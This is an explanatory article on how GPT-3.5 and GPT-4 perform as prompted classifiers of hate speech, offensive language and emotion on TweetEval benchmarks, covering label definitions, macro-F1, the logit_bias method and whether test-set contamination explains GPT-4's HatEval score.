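# Large Language Models as Classifiers of Offensive Language and Hate Speech, and the Problem of Test-Set Contamination

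## The benchmarks, the classifiers and the meaning of contamination

Automatic detection of offensive language and hate speech is a branch of natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language. A classifier takes a social media post and returns a label, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Platforms use classifiers to remove posts or queue them for human moderators, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections too large to read. For most of the field's history, building a good classifier meant training a model on thousands of hand-labelled posts. With large language models, the general text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, the user can instead describe the labels in a sentence or two, and the model assigns them without any training for the task.

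Researchers usually test how well the shortcut works on a benchmark, a public set of posts with known labels on which earlier models already have scores. But the large models were trained on text gathered from across the web, where the benchmarks are also posted. A model whose training data included the test posts and their labels could score well by reproducing memorized answers. This is called test-set contamination, and it is a possible problem in nearly every comparison between prompted models and trained ones.

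### What the labels mean

The usual definition of offensive language comes from OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, counts a post as offensive if it contains profanity or a targeted offence, "which can be veiled or direct". Swearing alone is enough, so one sample tweet that celebrates the end of somebody's worst experience is labelled "offensive" for a single swear word, although it insults nobody. Two further levels of labels record whether the offence has a target, and whether that target is an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an event. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a competition that reused the scheme, shortened the definition to "inappropriate language, insults, or threats", which leaves a lot to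 whoever decides what is inappropriate.

Hate speech is a separate category from offensive language, not simply a worse degree of it. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) starts from a common definition of hate speech as communication that disparages a person or group on the basis of a characteristic such as race, gender, nationality or religion. A post can meet this definition without swearing. One tweet in the test set, labelled hateful, asserts that there are no innocent people in detention centres and adds a hashtag demanding that they go back. Another, labelled not hateful, quotes the tweeter's mother, who jokingly calls herself a "bitch" while showing off new shoes. Under OLID's rule, the swear word alone would make that tweet offensive.

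Datasets also disagree about what counts as hate speech. HatEval, built by Basile and colleagues, opens with the broad definition but counts only hate against women and immigrants. Its annotation guidelines, reprinted in *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark of small text-classification tasks, count a tweet about immigrants as hateful only if it mainly targets immigrants or refugees and attacks a person for belonging to that category, not for individual traits. They explicitly exclude hate speech against other targets. *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a tweet disparaging men for being men is therefore "not hateful" in HatEval. In OLID, the same tweet would be labelled offensive, targeted and aimed at a group, the category that Zampieri and colleagues associate with hate speech. OLID's groups also include people who share a political affiliation, so insults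 to conservatives and insults to an ethnic minority get the same label.

Other competitions use different categories. *OffensEval 2023*, a survey of the field by Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), describes one series that splits offensive content into hate speech, offence and profanity, another that sorts posts into overt aggression, covert aggression and none, and a third that covers only sexism. A score for "hate speech detection" therefore means little without the name of the dataset, and a prompt that gives a model only the word "hateful" does not specify which definition applies.

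### Three tweet datasets

Many of the experiments with prompted models use TweetEval, a collection of seven English tweet-classification tasks. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues assembled it from existing competitions in *TWEETEVAL* (2020) because every group had been testing on different data in different ways. Each task has fixed sets of training tweets, validation tweets (for tuning a model) and test tweets (for the final score). Three of the tasks are relevant here.

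| TweetEval task | Origin | Labels | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | HatEval, 2019 | hateful, not hateful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,970 |
| Offensive | OLID, 2019 | offensive, not offensive | 11,916 | 1,324 | 860 |
| Emotion | SemEval-2018 | anger, joy, optimism, sadness | 3,257 | 374 | 1,421 |

All three benchmarks come from SemEval, a yearly series of contests in which organisers publish labelled data and teams submit their systems' predictions. For HatEval, Basile and colleagues gathered tweets by following the accounts of likely victims, downloading the histories of known haters and searching for keywords, some neutral ("migrant") and some abusive. At least three crowdworkers and two experts judged each tweet, and the label was decided by a majority vote among the crowd and the two experts. The original English test set has 3,000 tweets, half about women and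 half about immigrants, and 1,260 of the 3,000 (42%) are hateful. Only about 10% of the tweets that the annotators went through contained hate speech, but the organisers raised the proportion to get more balanced classes.

OLID's test set is smaller, with 860 tweets, of which 240 (28%) are offensive. Zampieri and colleagues collected the tweets using search terms that tend to turn up abuse, half of them political, such as "MAGA", "antifa" and "gun control". There is some doubt about how clear the labels are. *Offensiveness, Hate, Emotion and GPT* (Bauer, Preisig and Volk, 2024) takes the high agreement among OLID's expert annotators as a sign that the guidelines left little room for ambiguity, but that agreement (0.83 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was measured on 21 tweets. When crowdworkers labelled the full dataset, the first two to label each tweet agreed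 about 60% of the time. This was a stricter test because they had to match on all three levels of the labels, but it suggests that no classifier should be expected to match every label.

Emotion labels differ from the others because they describe the writer's state, not the post's effect on anyone. In *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018) showed each tweet to about seven people and asked which of eleven emotions, or none, best described the tweeter's emotional state. An emotion counted if more than a quarter of the responses named it, so two votes out of seven were enough, and a tweet could carry several labels. They chose this generous rule to keep the subtle cases that stricter projects discard.

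In TweetEval, Barbieri and colleagues kept only tweets with exactly one emotion, and of those only the four emotions with at least 300 training examples. Disgust applied to 37% of the original English tweets and optimism to 31%, yet the filter kept optimism and dropped disgust, presumably because disgust seldom appeared without anger. In the resulting four-class task, a classifier has to pick one of the four emotions even for a tweet that a reader would call disgusted.

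### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

The established way to build a classifier from such data starts with a model like BERT, which Google released in 2018, or its successor RoBERTa. These models are small by current standards. They train on raw text by predicting hidden words, and in doing so learn to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context. Because they cannot chat, an engineer who wants labels from one has to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of the task.

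Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa by adding a single layer that turns the model's final output into one score per label, then training the new layer and all the old weights together. In this training, the model predicts labels for some training tweets, and the procedure compares the predictions with the human labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. They tried four step sizes for the adjustments, stopped when results on the validation tweets no longer improved, and repeated each run three times. Their best version was trained on another 60 million unlabelled tweets before fine-tuning.

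On two of the three tasks, that version did about as well on the test tweets as on the validation tweets. On hate speech, it fell from 0.78 to 0.52, on a scale, explained below, where 1 is perfect. Barbieri and colleagues attribute the drop to when the tweets were collected. The test tweets date from July to September 2018, while most of the training tweets about women came from an earlier collection, so the topics differ. This is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is applied to. Scores were also low in the 2019 contest, where the best of 69 English entries reached 0.65 and the average was 0.45. Basile and colleagues compared the top three systems and found 569 tweets that all three got wrong, 507 of which were harmless tweets flagged as hateful. The fine-tuned scores on HatEval are thus low enough that a prompted model shows little by beating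 them.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. In zero-shot prompting, the user writes an instruction that names the task and the permitted labels, appends the post, and takes the model's reply as the label. Because a chat model may also reply with commentary, experimenters have to restrict its output or extract the label from it. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few labelled examples before the post. Bauer and colleagues picked twelve at random from the training tweets, with equal numbers for each label, and presented them as if they were earlier exchanges in the conversation.

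On a dataset like HatEval, the examples in a prompt can change the task as well as help the model with it. A tweet that insults men, labelled "not hateful", shows part of the annotators' rules that the instruction alone leaves out. Twelve randomly drawn tweets may not include one like it, and they may include a labelling mistake, so the choice of tweets is one of the experiment's variables.

### Precision, recall and macro-F1

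The simplest score would be accuracy, the share of posts with the right label, and it is a poor one when the classes are unequal. A program that calls every tweet harmless is 58% accurate on HatEval and 72% accurate on OLID. The field prefers a measure that starts from two questions about each class. Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it. Recall is the share of posts deserving a label that get it. F1 combines them in a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

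$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In a sample of 100 tweets with HatEval's proportions, 42 would be hateful and 58 would not. A model that flags tweets too readily might flag 80 of them, including 40 of the 42 hateful ones.

| | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (42) | 40 | 2 |
| Not hateful (58) | 40 | 18 |

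For the class "hate", precision is 40 out of 80, or 0.50, and recall is 40 out of 42, or 0.95, which gives an F1 of 0.66. For "not hate" the picture is reversed. The model left 20 tweets unflagged and 18 of them were indeed harmless, a precision of 0.90, but it recognised only 18 of the 58 harmless tweets, a recall of 0.31. That F1 is 0.46. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.56. (Many papers multiply by 100 and write 56.)

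This model gets 58 tweets right, as many as the program that never flags anything. Their macro-F1 scores differ because the program that never flags anything has an F1 of zero for "hate". Its macro-F1 is 0.37, which Basile and colleagues report as a baseline. The same program scores 0.42 on OLID. These baselines, rather than zero, are the reference points for any score on the two datasets.

Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight whatever its size, but the score still depends on how common hate is. Suppose the same model classifies 1,000 tweets of which 100 are hateful, a proportion closer to what HatEval's annotators saw before the rebalancing. If its error rates for each class stay the same, it catches about 95 of the 100 hateful tweets and also flags some 620 of the 900 harmless ones. Precision drops from 0.50 to about 0.13. A moderation team would notice the drop at once, but could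 not have predicted it from the benchmark score.

### Four kinds of contamination

All these scores rest on the assumption that the test tweets are new to the model. This is fairly easy to ensure for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, but not for a large language model, which may have been exposed to the test set in several ways. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes exposure to a test set's text, to its labels and to its annotation guidelines. Other work adds a fourth kind, exposure to the task. The four kinds affect the validity of a zero-shot claim very differently.

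Text contamination means that the model was trained on the test posts without their labels. It may have learned the slang, names and current disputes in the posts, but not how the annotators labelled them. Sainz and colleagues count this as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, do not, because they reserve the term for leaks that give a clue to the right answer, though they expect training on the test inputs to raise scores somewhat. The model's results are still zero-shot in the literal sense, since it has seen no labelled examples, but they cannot support claims about how it would handle posts it has never seen. For HatEval, this also undermines the comparison with fine-tuned models, which were at a disadvantage precisely because the test tweets were unfamiliar to them.

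Label contamination is the serious case. If a model was trained on the test posts together with their labels, Sainz and colleagues consider the experiment "completely invalidated". If it was trained on the labelled training posts but not the labelled test posts, it can still be compared fairly with models fine-tuned on those same training posts, but its results are no longer zero-shot or few-shot. Their example is GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed that it had mixed part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into GPT-4's training data, so the model's results on that benchmark are not zero-shot, even if they are genuine.

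A model may also have been trained on a dataset's annotation guidelines, which would give it the labelling rules without any of the labels, as if the guidelines were in the prompt. The advantage would be modest on most datasets but could be large on HatEval, where the hardest thing for a newcomer is the unannounced restriction to hate speech against women and immigrants. Exposure to the guidelines also makes memorised labels harder to detect, because a model that applies the restriction without being told may have memorised labelled tweets or may only have been trained on a public document of a page or two.

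Finally, task contamination means that the model has trained on labelled examples of the same task, possibly from different datasets. A model trained on ten other hate-speech datasets has already learned from examples of the task, even if it has never seen HatEval. Palavalli and colleagues call this "prior task understanding", a category that also includes guideline contamination. They do not regard it as contamination of the test set, but they accept that it can break the assumption behind "zero-shot".

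Their experiments suggest that this last kind is substantial. They continued the general training of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, on the test items of several summarisation and question-answering datasets, answers included, and then fine-tuned it on the ordinary training items. They trained a second set of models the same way, but replaced the test items with an equal number of fresh items from the same datasets. The two sets often scored about the same, so much of the benefit of contamination seems to have come from practice with that type of material rather than from the answers themselves. Only models fine-tuned directly on the test items did clearly better. The result may not carry over to GPT-4 and hate speech, because GPT-2 is weak by current standards and writing a summary is not much like choosing between two labels, where memorising one word is enough to answer correctly. It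 does show that a contaminated model's high score does not necessarily come from memory.

### Why tweet datasets are exposed

A tweet in a benchmark has usually been published at least twice, first on Twitter, from which other sites quote and archive posts, and again when researchers released their data. HatEval's English training tweets came out in September 2018 and the contest's evaluation phase followed in January 2019, according to CodaLab's competition page, *SemEval 2019 Task 5*. Contestants at first got the test tweets without labels, but by 2020 TweetEval had put both the tweets and the labels on GitHub, well before OpenAI trained GPT-4. HatEval's organisers also posted the guidelines on GitHub, and *RAFT* includes them too.

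The form in which a dataset is stored affects which kind of contamination it can cause. The TweetEval repository keeps each task's test tweets in one text file and their labels, as bare digits, in another, matched by line number. A model trained on both files would have to match up two lists hundreds or thousands of lines long to learn anything from the labels, so this copy looks more likely to cause text contamination than label contamination. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, poses a greater risk of label contamination because each record holds both the tweet and its label. Hugging Face's *TweetEval*, the card that describes this copy, tells users to ask HatEval's makers for permission, but the data are available there regardless. Mirror sites hold further copies that nobody keeps track of.

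None of this proves that a particular model trained on a particular file, but test sets on GitHub have ended up in training data. Sainz and colleagues cite an audit of C4, a large web corpus that Google used to train its T5 models. The auditors found that C4 contained the test sets of several benchmarks, which had come from GitHub. Evaluating a model can also expose test data to its owner. Anyone who tests a hosted model, one that runs on its owner's computers, has to send it the test posts, and a few-shot prompt also includes labelled examples. If the owner later trains on what users submit, the evaluation contaminates the next version. Researchers could search for the tweets in a model's training data if it were open, but the owners of the best-known hosted models do not publish theirs, so outsiders have to infer what it contains from how the models behave.

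## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three Twitter benchmarks

Bauer and colleagues, computational linguists at the University of Zurich, ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the emotion, hate and offensive tasks in TweetEval and compared their scores with those of the best fine-tuned models on its public leaderboard. GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4, in March 2023.

### Turning a text generator into a classifier

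A chat model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. This process does not restrict the reply to a list of labels. In 2021 Winata and colleagues described a method that ignores the reply and picks the label word with the highest probability. Bauer's group could not use this method because OpenAI's API (the interface through which programs send requests to its models) did not give them the full set of probabilities.

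They used a setting called logit_bias instead. The user picks some tokens and gives each a number from -100 to 100, which the system adds to the token's logit before choosing the next token, according to OpenAI's API reference. In the company's help pages, OpenAI explains that -100 will usually block a token and that 100 amounts to exclusive selection. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $b_i$ is its bias, the probability of the token becomes

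$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

When every label gets the same large bias, all other tokens drop to practically zero, but the ratio between any two labels stays the same. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, "no" 10%, and everything else 60%. After the bias, "yes" has 75% and "no" has 25%. The model can now only answer with a label, and the bias has not favoured either one. (The user also has to turn off random sampling, or this model would still answer "no" a quarter of the time.)

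The bias applies to tokens rather than words, which makes the method fiddly. A label such as "not-offensive" takes several tokens. According to a newer version of OpenAI's help page, a capital letter or leading space can change how a word splits into tokens, and boosting one token can also affect other words that contain it.

The method also discards information, because a forced label looks the same whether the model was certain, undecided or about to refuse. With the probabilities, a researcher could flag a tweet only when "hateful" reached, say, 80%. GPT-3.5's results on HatEval suggest that it needed some adjustment of this kind. The method also does not work on every later model. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, lists logit_bias among the settings that reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) do not support.

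### The prompt and the twelve examples

The short prompt extended OpenAI's default instruction, "you are a helpful assistant", by telling the model to classify tweets and listing the permitted labels. It did not define hate speech or mention women or immigrants, HatEval's two target groups. Bauer and colleagues considered the exact wording irrelevant because their method only compares the probabilities of the labels. This claim seems too strong, since those probabilities depend on the prompt, and a version that named both groups greatly raised GPT-3.5's score.

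In the few-shot runs both models got the same twelve labelled tweets. Bauer's group had planned to use four datasets with two to four classes each, and twelve is the smallest number that divides evenly by two, three and four. The fourth dataset, on positive, negative and neutral sentiment, appears only in the paper's appendix. GPT-3.5 scored 70.8 on it both with and without examples, against 73.7 for the best fine-tuned model. (The measure there is average recall, not macro-F1.)

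The GPT-3.5 runs took place between October and December 2023 and the GPT-4 runs in January and February 2024. Both used dated versions from June 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-4-0613. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives shutdown dates of 13 September 2024 for the GPT-3.5 version and 23 October 2026 for the GPT-4 version, so nobody can now rerun the experiment on the same models through the ordinary API.

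### The scores

The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, 12-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, 12-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 74.7 | 75.7 | 67.2 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Hate | 42.6 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 56.4 |
| Offensive | 72.6 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 69.9 | 82.2 |

The fine-tuned scores come from two small models pre-trained on tweets, TimeLM for emotion and offensive language and BERTweet for hate speech. On offensive language, TimeLM scores five points higher than GPT-4's best result. On emotion, TimeLM and GPT-4 with examples differ by only 0.3 points. That is too small to matter, since Barbieri and colleagues' best model varied by a standard deviation of 1.2 points across three fine-tuning runs on the same task.

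On hate speech, both GPT models can beat the fine-tuned model, but that model scored only 56.4. Fermi, the team that won the original HatEval contest, scored 65.1 with a method that was simple even for 2019. According to Basile and colleagues, Fermi used an existing Google model to convert each tweet into a list of numbers, then trained a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) on the results. The contest's test set and TweetEval's differ by about 30 tweets in 3,000, so the scores are nearly, but not strictly, comparable. GPT-4 never beats Fermi's score, and only GPT-3.5 with twelve examples is clearly above it.

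### Why examples helped GPT-3.5 on hate speech

Giving GPT-3.5 twelve examples raised its hate score by 27 points, by far the largest change in the table. Bauer and colleagues attribute the gain to HatEval's restricted definition of hate speech. Without examples, only 45% of the tweets that GPT-3.5 classified as hateful were labeled hateful in the dataset. With examples, the share rose to over 60%. They conclude that twelve examples were enough for the model to learn which target groups the definition covered.

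The 45% is worse than it sounds. Since 42% of the test tweets are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would get 42% right. Together with the macro-F1 of 42.6, the figure also allows a rough reconstruction of what GPT-3.5 did. In a sample of 100 tweets, 42 of them hateful, it would have flagged about 91, catching 41 of the hateful tweets along with 50 of the 58 others. (The arithmetic also fits a model that flagged only about seven tweets, but that would be an odd result for a model whose idea of hate speech was supposedly too broad.)

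The restriction to two target groups can hardly explain why GPT-3.5 flagged 50 of the 58 harmless tweets. Most of those 58 would have to contain hate against other groups, but the organisers had specifically collected tweets about women and immigrants. GPT-3.5 probably also had a much lower threshold than the annotators and flagged tweets for swearing, crude jokes or hostile politics.

The twelve examples may have helped mostly by making the model less likely to flag tweets as hateful. Six are hateful and six are not. None of the six non-hateful ones attacks some other group, which would have shown the restriction to certain target groups most directly. One tells another user that they are "hysterical", one uses the word "skank", and one is sarcastic about women who report rape. From these a model could learn that a rude or sexist tweet may still count as "not hateful", but it could infer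 the target groups only indirectly, from the topics of the tweets. The definition does matter, since the prompt that named the groups worked about as well as the examples.

GPT-4 had a much higher zero-shot score, 64.9, but scored two points lower when given the same examples. Bauer's group suspects that peculiarities in the examples misled it, and some of them could have done so. "Skank" appears in both a hateful tweet and a harmless one. A plain statement that Austria proposes to send troops abroad to stop migrants is labeled "hate", while a headline about Angela Merkel and a row over refugees is labeled "not-hate". A rule that fits all twelve examples would be hard to state. The group had not expected GPT-4 to do so well without knowing the dataset's definition, and suspects that it had seen the test set during training.

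### Why fine-tuned models do badly on HatEval

Other classifiers fine-tuned on the same tweets as BERTweet also score low on HatEval's test set. Barbieri and colleagues trained several quite different ones, and all of them did far worse on the test set than on the validation set.

| Classifier | Hate, validation | Hate, test | Offensive, validation | Offensive, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on words and letter sequences | 73.1 | 36.7 | 72.7 | 52.3 |
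| FastText, a simple word-based model | 71.7 | 50.6 | 70.0 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 76.5 | 46.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| RoBERTa with further training on tweets | 77.8 | 52.3 | 77.2 | 80.5 |

The support vector machine scored the same as a program that never flags anything. RoBERTa lost 30 points on hate and gained two on offensive language. The validation tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets, but the test tweets did not. Overfitting, in which a model learns its training tweets too closely to handle new ones, would not explain these results, because the validation tweets were also new to the models.

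*Stop PropagHate at SemEval-2019 Tasks 5 and 6* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Nunes, 2019) describes a classifier entered in the contest. It scored 74 when repeatedly tested on held-out parts of the training tweets, 68 on the development tweets, and 45 in the contest itself. The same design scored 78, 80 and 74 at the corresponding stages of the OffensEval contest, which used OLID. The paper reports that about 42% of tweets were hateful in both the training and the test data, so a change in that share does not explain the drop to 45.

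The usual explanation is that most of the training tweets about women came from an earlier collection. A fine-tuned classifier learns which words, names and hashtags go with each label in its training data, and some of those associations no longer hold when the topics change. In the English data from Basile and colleagues, the tweets about women did change in at least one way, with the share of hateful ones aimed at a particular person rising from 65% in the training set to 81% in the test set.

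But timing probably isn't the only cause. HatEval also had a Spanish half, which the organisers describe as collected on the same schedule, and it didn't have the same problem. The average entry scored 68 in Spanish and 45 in English. The organisers' baseline, a simple word-frequency classifier, scored 70 in Spanish and 45 in English. Something specific to the English test set seems to make it difficult. Separate scores for the two targets would help to settle this. The training tweets about immigrants came from the same months as the test tweets, so if timing were the main cause, classifiers should do much better on the tweets about immigrants.

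Bauer and colleagues see HatEval as a realistic test because a classifier in use always has to label posts newer than its training data. They think the main advantage of a large language model is that it needs no training set that can go out of date. Their results support this only partly. Without examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than the model fine-tuned on the outdated training set. It did better than that model after seeing twelve tweets, which, according to the paper's text, came from the same training set. A few examples may show GPT-3.5 roughly what the annotators wanted without also teaching it the thousands of outdated associations in the full set of 9,000.

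The GPT models' advantage also depends on the shift between training and test data. The best fine-tuned model scored almost 80 on validation tweets, which resemble its training data, and neither GPT model came near that on HatEval's test set. The two sets contain different tweets, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a team with its own recent labelled posts would still have done better by fine-tuning a model.

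### Why examples hurt on offensive language

On OLID, the examples lowered GPT-3.5's score by five points and GPT-4's by seven. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the randomly chosen tweets "were more confusing than helpful". They note that checking this would require carefully selected or handwritten examples, which they did not try.

Some of the tweets look confusing. One is labelled "offensive" although it only remarks that something had at first looked like "Antifa training". Another calls Antifa "sick and demented" but is labelled "not-offensive". Under OLID's definition, the labels should arguably be reversed. An annotator may have seen context missing from the tweet, or may have made a mistake. A few odd labels do little harm in a training set of 11,916 tweets, but two in a prompt make up a sixth of the examples.

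The proportion of offensive tweets among the examples may also have mattered. The paper's text describes an equal number of examples per class, but the printed list for this task has seven offensive tweets and five inoffensive ones. Only 28% of the test set is offensive, so if the models matched their answers to the proportion in the examples, they would have flagged too many tweets. On HatEval, six of the twelve examples and 42% of the test tweets were hateful, so the same effect would have brought the share of flagged tweets close to the true one and corrected GPT-3.5's tendency to flag almost everything. This is a guess. Precision and recall for the offensive task would be a good test of it, but the paper does not report them.

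The experiment used one set of twelve example tweets in the prompt for each task. With 860 test tweets, drops of five and seven points are probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of test tweets, but they could easily be due to the choice of examples. Trying several sets of examples and reporting the spread of the scores would have separated the effect of giving examples in general from the effect of these particular ones.

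The same caution applies to the paper's claim that GPT-4 is more sensitive to examples than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's score changed more on two tasks. It rose 13 points on emotion, where GPT-3.5's changed by one, and fell seven on offensive language, where GPT-3.5's changed by five. But on hate speech, GPT-3.5's score changed by 27 points and GPT-4's by two. Three tasks with one draw each are not enough to establish a general difference between the models.

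### Swapping the labels

Bauer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 distinguished hate from offence by swapping the questions for two datasets. Without giving examples, they asked it to label the HatEval tweets as offensive or not offensive and the OLID tweets as hateful or not hateful, then scored the answers as if the two words meant the same thing. GPT-3.5 scored 70.6 on OLID, against 71.6 for the correct question in the same table, and 39.9 on HatEval, against 42.6.

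The swap lowered GPT-3.5's score on OLID by only a point, which suggests that the model treated "hateful" and "offensive" as near-synonyms, both meaning roughly "unpleasant". If it had distinguished sharply between them, its score should have fallen much further, because a model that flagged only hate speech would have missed many tweets that OLID counts as offensive merely for swearing. GPT-3.5's many false alarms on HatEval also fit this interpretation.

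Despite the similar scores, the model may have labeled some tweets differently under the two prompts, because two sets of predictions can get different tweets wrong and still have the same macro-F1. Counting the labels that changed between the prompts would test this directly, but the appendix doesn't include that count, and it reports the swap only for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's much higher zero-shot score on HatEval could mean that it separated the two categories better.

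### Emotion

On the emotion benchmark, GPT-4 trailed GPT-3.5 by more than seven points without examples in the prompt and led by almost five with them. The paper prints four tweets with both models' zero-shot answers, which give some idea of what could go wrong. For "In need of a change! #restless", both models chose optimism, but the dataset's label is sadness. For a tweet that asks whether something looks boring, GPT-4 chose anger, but the label is again sadness. Many readers would agree with the models, or at least be unsure.

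Errors like these come partly from the dataset's conventions, which examples can convey well. The twelve example tweets for emotion, three for each label, include a religious message about rejection and a line about black music's relationship with literary tradition, both labelled "optimism". A model that sees them may infer that the label covers more than cheerful predictions. GPT-4 may have made better use of such hints than GPT-3.5, which gained only a point, but that too is based on a single draw. Later tests of ChatGPT and its successors provide more evidence on emotion.

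### Discrepancies in the paper

GPT-3.5's zero-shot score on offensive language is 72.6 in the main results table and 71.6 in the appendix. The other scores in the two tables agree, apart from rounding, so this may be a typo or a leftover from a different run. The discrepancy makes little difference to the results. Depending on which figure is right, swapping the labels on OLID lowers the score by one or two points, and adding examples lowers it by four or five.

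The second discrepancy, which could have been more serious, concerns the source of the few-shot examples. According to the text, they were randomly selected from the training set, but the appendix tables that list them have headings such as "Tweet from the Hate-Speech Test Set". If the headings are right, the prompts included twelve labelled test tweets that the models then had to classify. The effect on the scores would still be small, because twelve tweets are 1.4% of OLID's test set, 0.8% of the emotion test set and 0.4% of HatEval's. Even copying all twelve labels from the prompt could not account for GPT-3.5's 27-point gain on hate speech, and the scores on offensive language went down.

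## Had GPT-4 seen the hate-speech test set?

Bauer and colleagues base their suspicion that GPT-4 had seen HatEval on its zero-shot score. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. HatEval counts only hate against women and immigrants, so a model needs to know about this restriction to do well.
2. The zero-shot prompt did not mention it.
3. GPT-4 still scored 64.9, against 56.4 for the best model fine-tuned on tweets labelled under that definition.
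4. So GPT-4 had probably met the dataset during its training.

Bauer's group had no way to check whether GPT-4 had seen the test set, and the paper is inconsistent about how certain this is. In the results section, they write that it is "possible" GPT-4 saw it, either in its general training or in instruction tuning (further training on instructions paired with good replies). In the conclusion, they present the results as evidence that GPT-4 "has in fact seen" the dataset.

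### How HatEval could have reached GPT-4

The strongest part of the case for contamination is that the test labels were public well before OpenAI trained GPT-4. A copy on Hugging Face, *task333 hateeval classification hate en*, is more worrying than the one on GitHub. Each record opens with the rule that a post hateful towards anyone other than immigrants and women counts as non-hateful, then gives worked examples, and ends with a tweet and the expected answer. For one tweet built around a slur for gay men, the expected answer is "Non-hateful".

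This is the usual format for instruction tuning. A model trained on the file would learn the restriction and the labels together, in nearly the same form as the question Bauer's group later asked. But the records do not show whether their tweets come from HatEval's training or test set, and outsiders do not know whether OpenAI used this file or anything like it.

Researchers may also have given OpenAI the tweets when they tested its models. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of 255 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets in ways that allowed OpenAI to train on them. For 142 of these datasets, the exposed portion was over 95%. One example is the test set from a 2016 SemEval contest on detecting stance in tweets, which is also one of TweetEval's seven tasks. A zero-shot evaluation sends the posts without their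 labels, though, so this mainly causes text contamination.

Some exposure is therefore quite plausible before anyone looks at a score. How much the score adds is a separate matter, and Bayes' rule keeps the two apart:

$$\frac{P(\text{seen} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{not seen} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{seen})}{P(\text{not seen})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{seen})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{not seen})}$$

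The public copies affect the first factor on the right. The inference from GPT-4's score depends on the second, and is valid only if a GPT-4 that had never seen HatEval would have been unlikely to score about 65.

### The score to beat

A score above 56.4 is not very impressive, given the mismatch between HatEval's training and test tweets. *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection* shows the size of this mismatch by reporting what share of the tweets containing certain phrases are labelled hateful.

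| Phrase | Training and validation tweets | Test tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "build the wall" or "build that wall" | 97% | 35% |
| "MAGA" | 88% | 29% |
| "illegal aliens" | 89% | 33% |
| "bitch" | 79% | 46% |

A classifier fine-tuned on these data learns that a call to build the wall is almost always hateful, but about two thirds of the test tweets containing such a call are not. One network trained for the same paper caught 94% of the hateful test tweets but wrongly flagged 1,564 of 2,971 tweets as hateful. Of those wrongly flagged tweets, 80% contained at least one of the listed phrases or "make America great again" spelled out.

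Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*, tried to remove the mismatch by merging HatEval's English training, development and test tweets, shuffling them, and splitting them again in the original proportions. Their classifier, a combination of small BERT-type models, scored 49 on the official test set and 73 on the reshuffled one. They also retuned the classifier, so the new split may not explain the whole gain, but it probably explains most of it.

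GPT-4 did not need the outdated training set, so it could beat 56.4 without having seen the test set. Much weaker models come close. On *RAFT*'s version of the task, BART scored 54.3 without any labelled tweets. Its only relevant training was in judging whether one sentence followed from another.

The mismatch also makes contamination with HatEval's labelled training tweets, but not its test tweets, a poor explanation. GPT-4 would have learned some of the same bad associations about walls and illegal aliens from them. These associations might have misled it less than they mislead a small model, but they would hardly have helped.

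A better comparison is Fermi's winning score of 65.1 in the 2019 contest, which GPT-4 practically matched. According to Basile and colleagues, Fermi trained only on the organisers' data, and contestants did not have the test labels, so a score of 65 is possible without contamination.

The winning score of 65.1 was unusual, however. The runner-up scored only 57.1. *Fermi at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Indurthi, Syed and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winning combination of methods had been one of the team's worst on the development tweets, with an accuracy of 57.13% and an F1 of 41.54. A classifier would get exactly these figures by labelling every tweet "not hateful", if 57.13% of the tweets were harmless and the F1 scores were weighted by class size. The team's best combination on the development tweets had scored 71. The paper suggests that the development and test sets differed. With 69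 entries in the contest, the winner may also have been lucky. The winning score shows that an uncontaminated system can reach GPT-4's score, but not that a good one normally would.

### What the definition was worth

Bauer and colleagues report in an appendix that GPT-3.5's zero-shot score rose from 42.6 to 72.0 when they added HatEval's restriction to its prompt. Adding the twelve examples as well lowered the score slightly, to 70.8.

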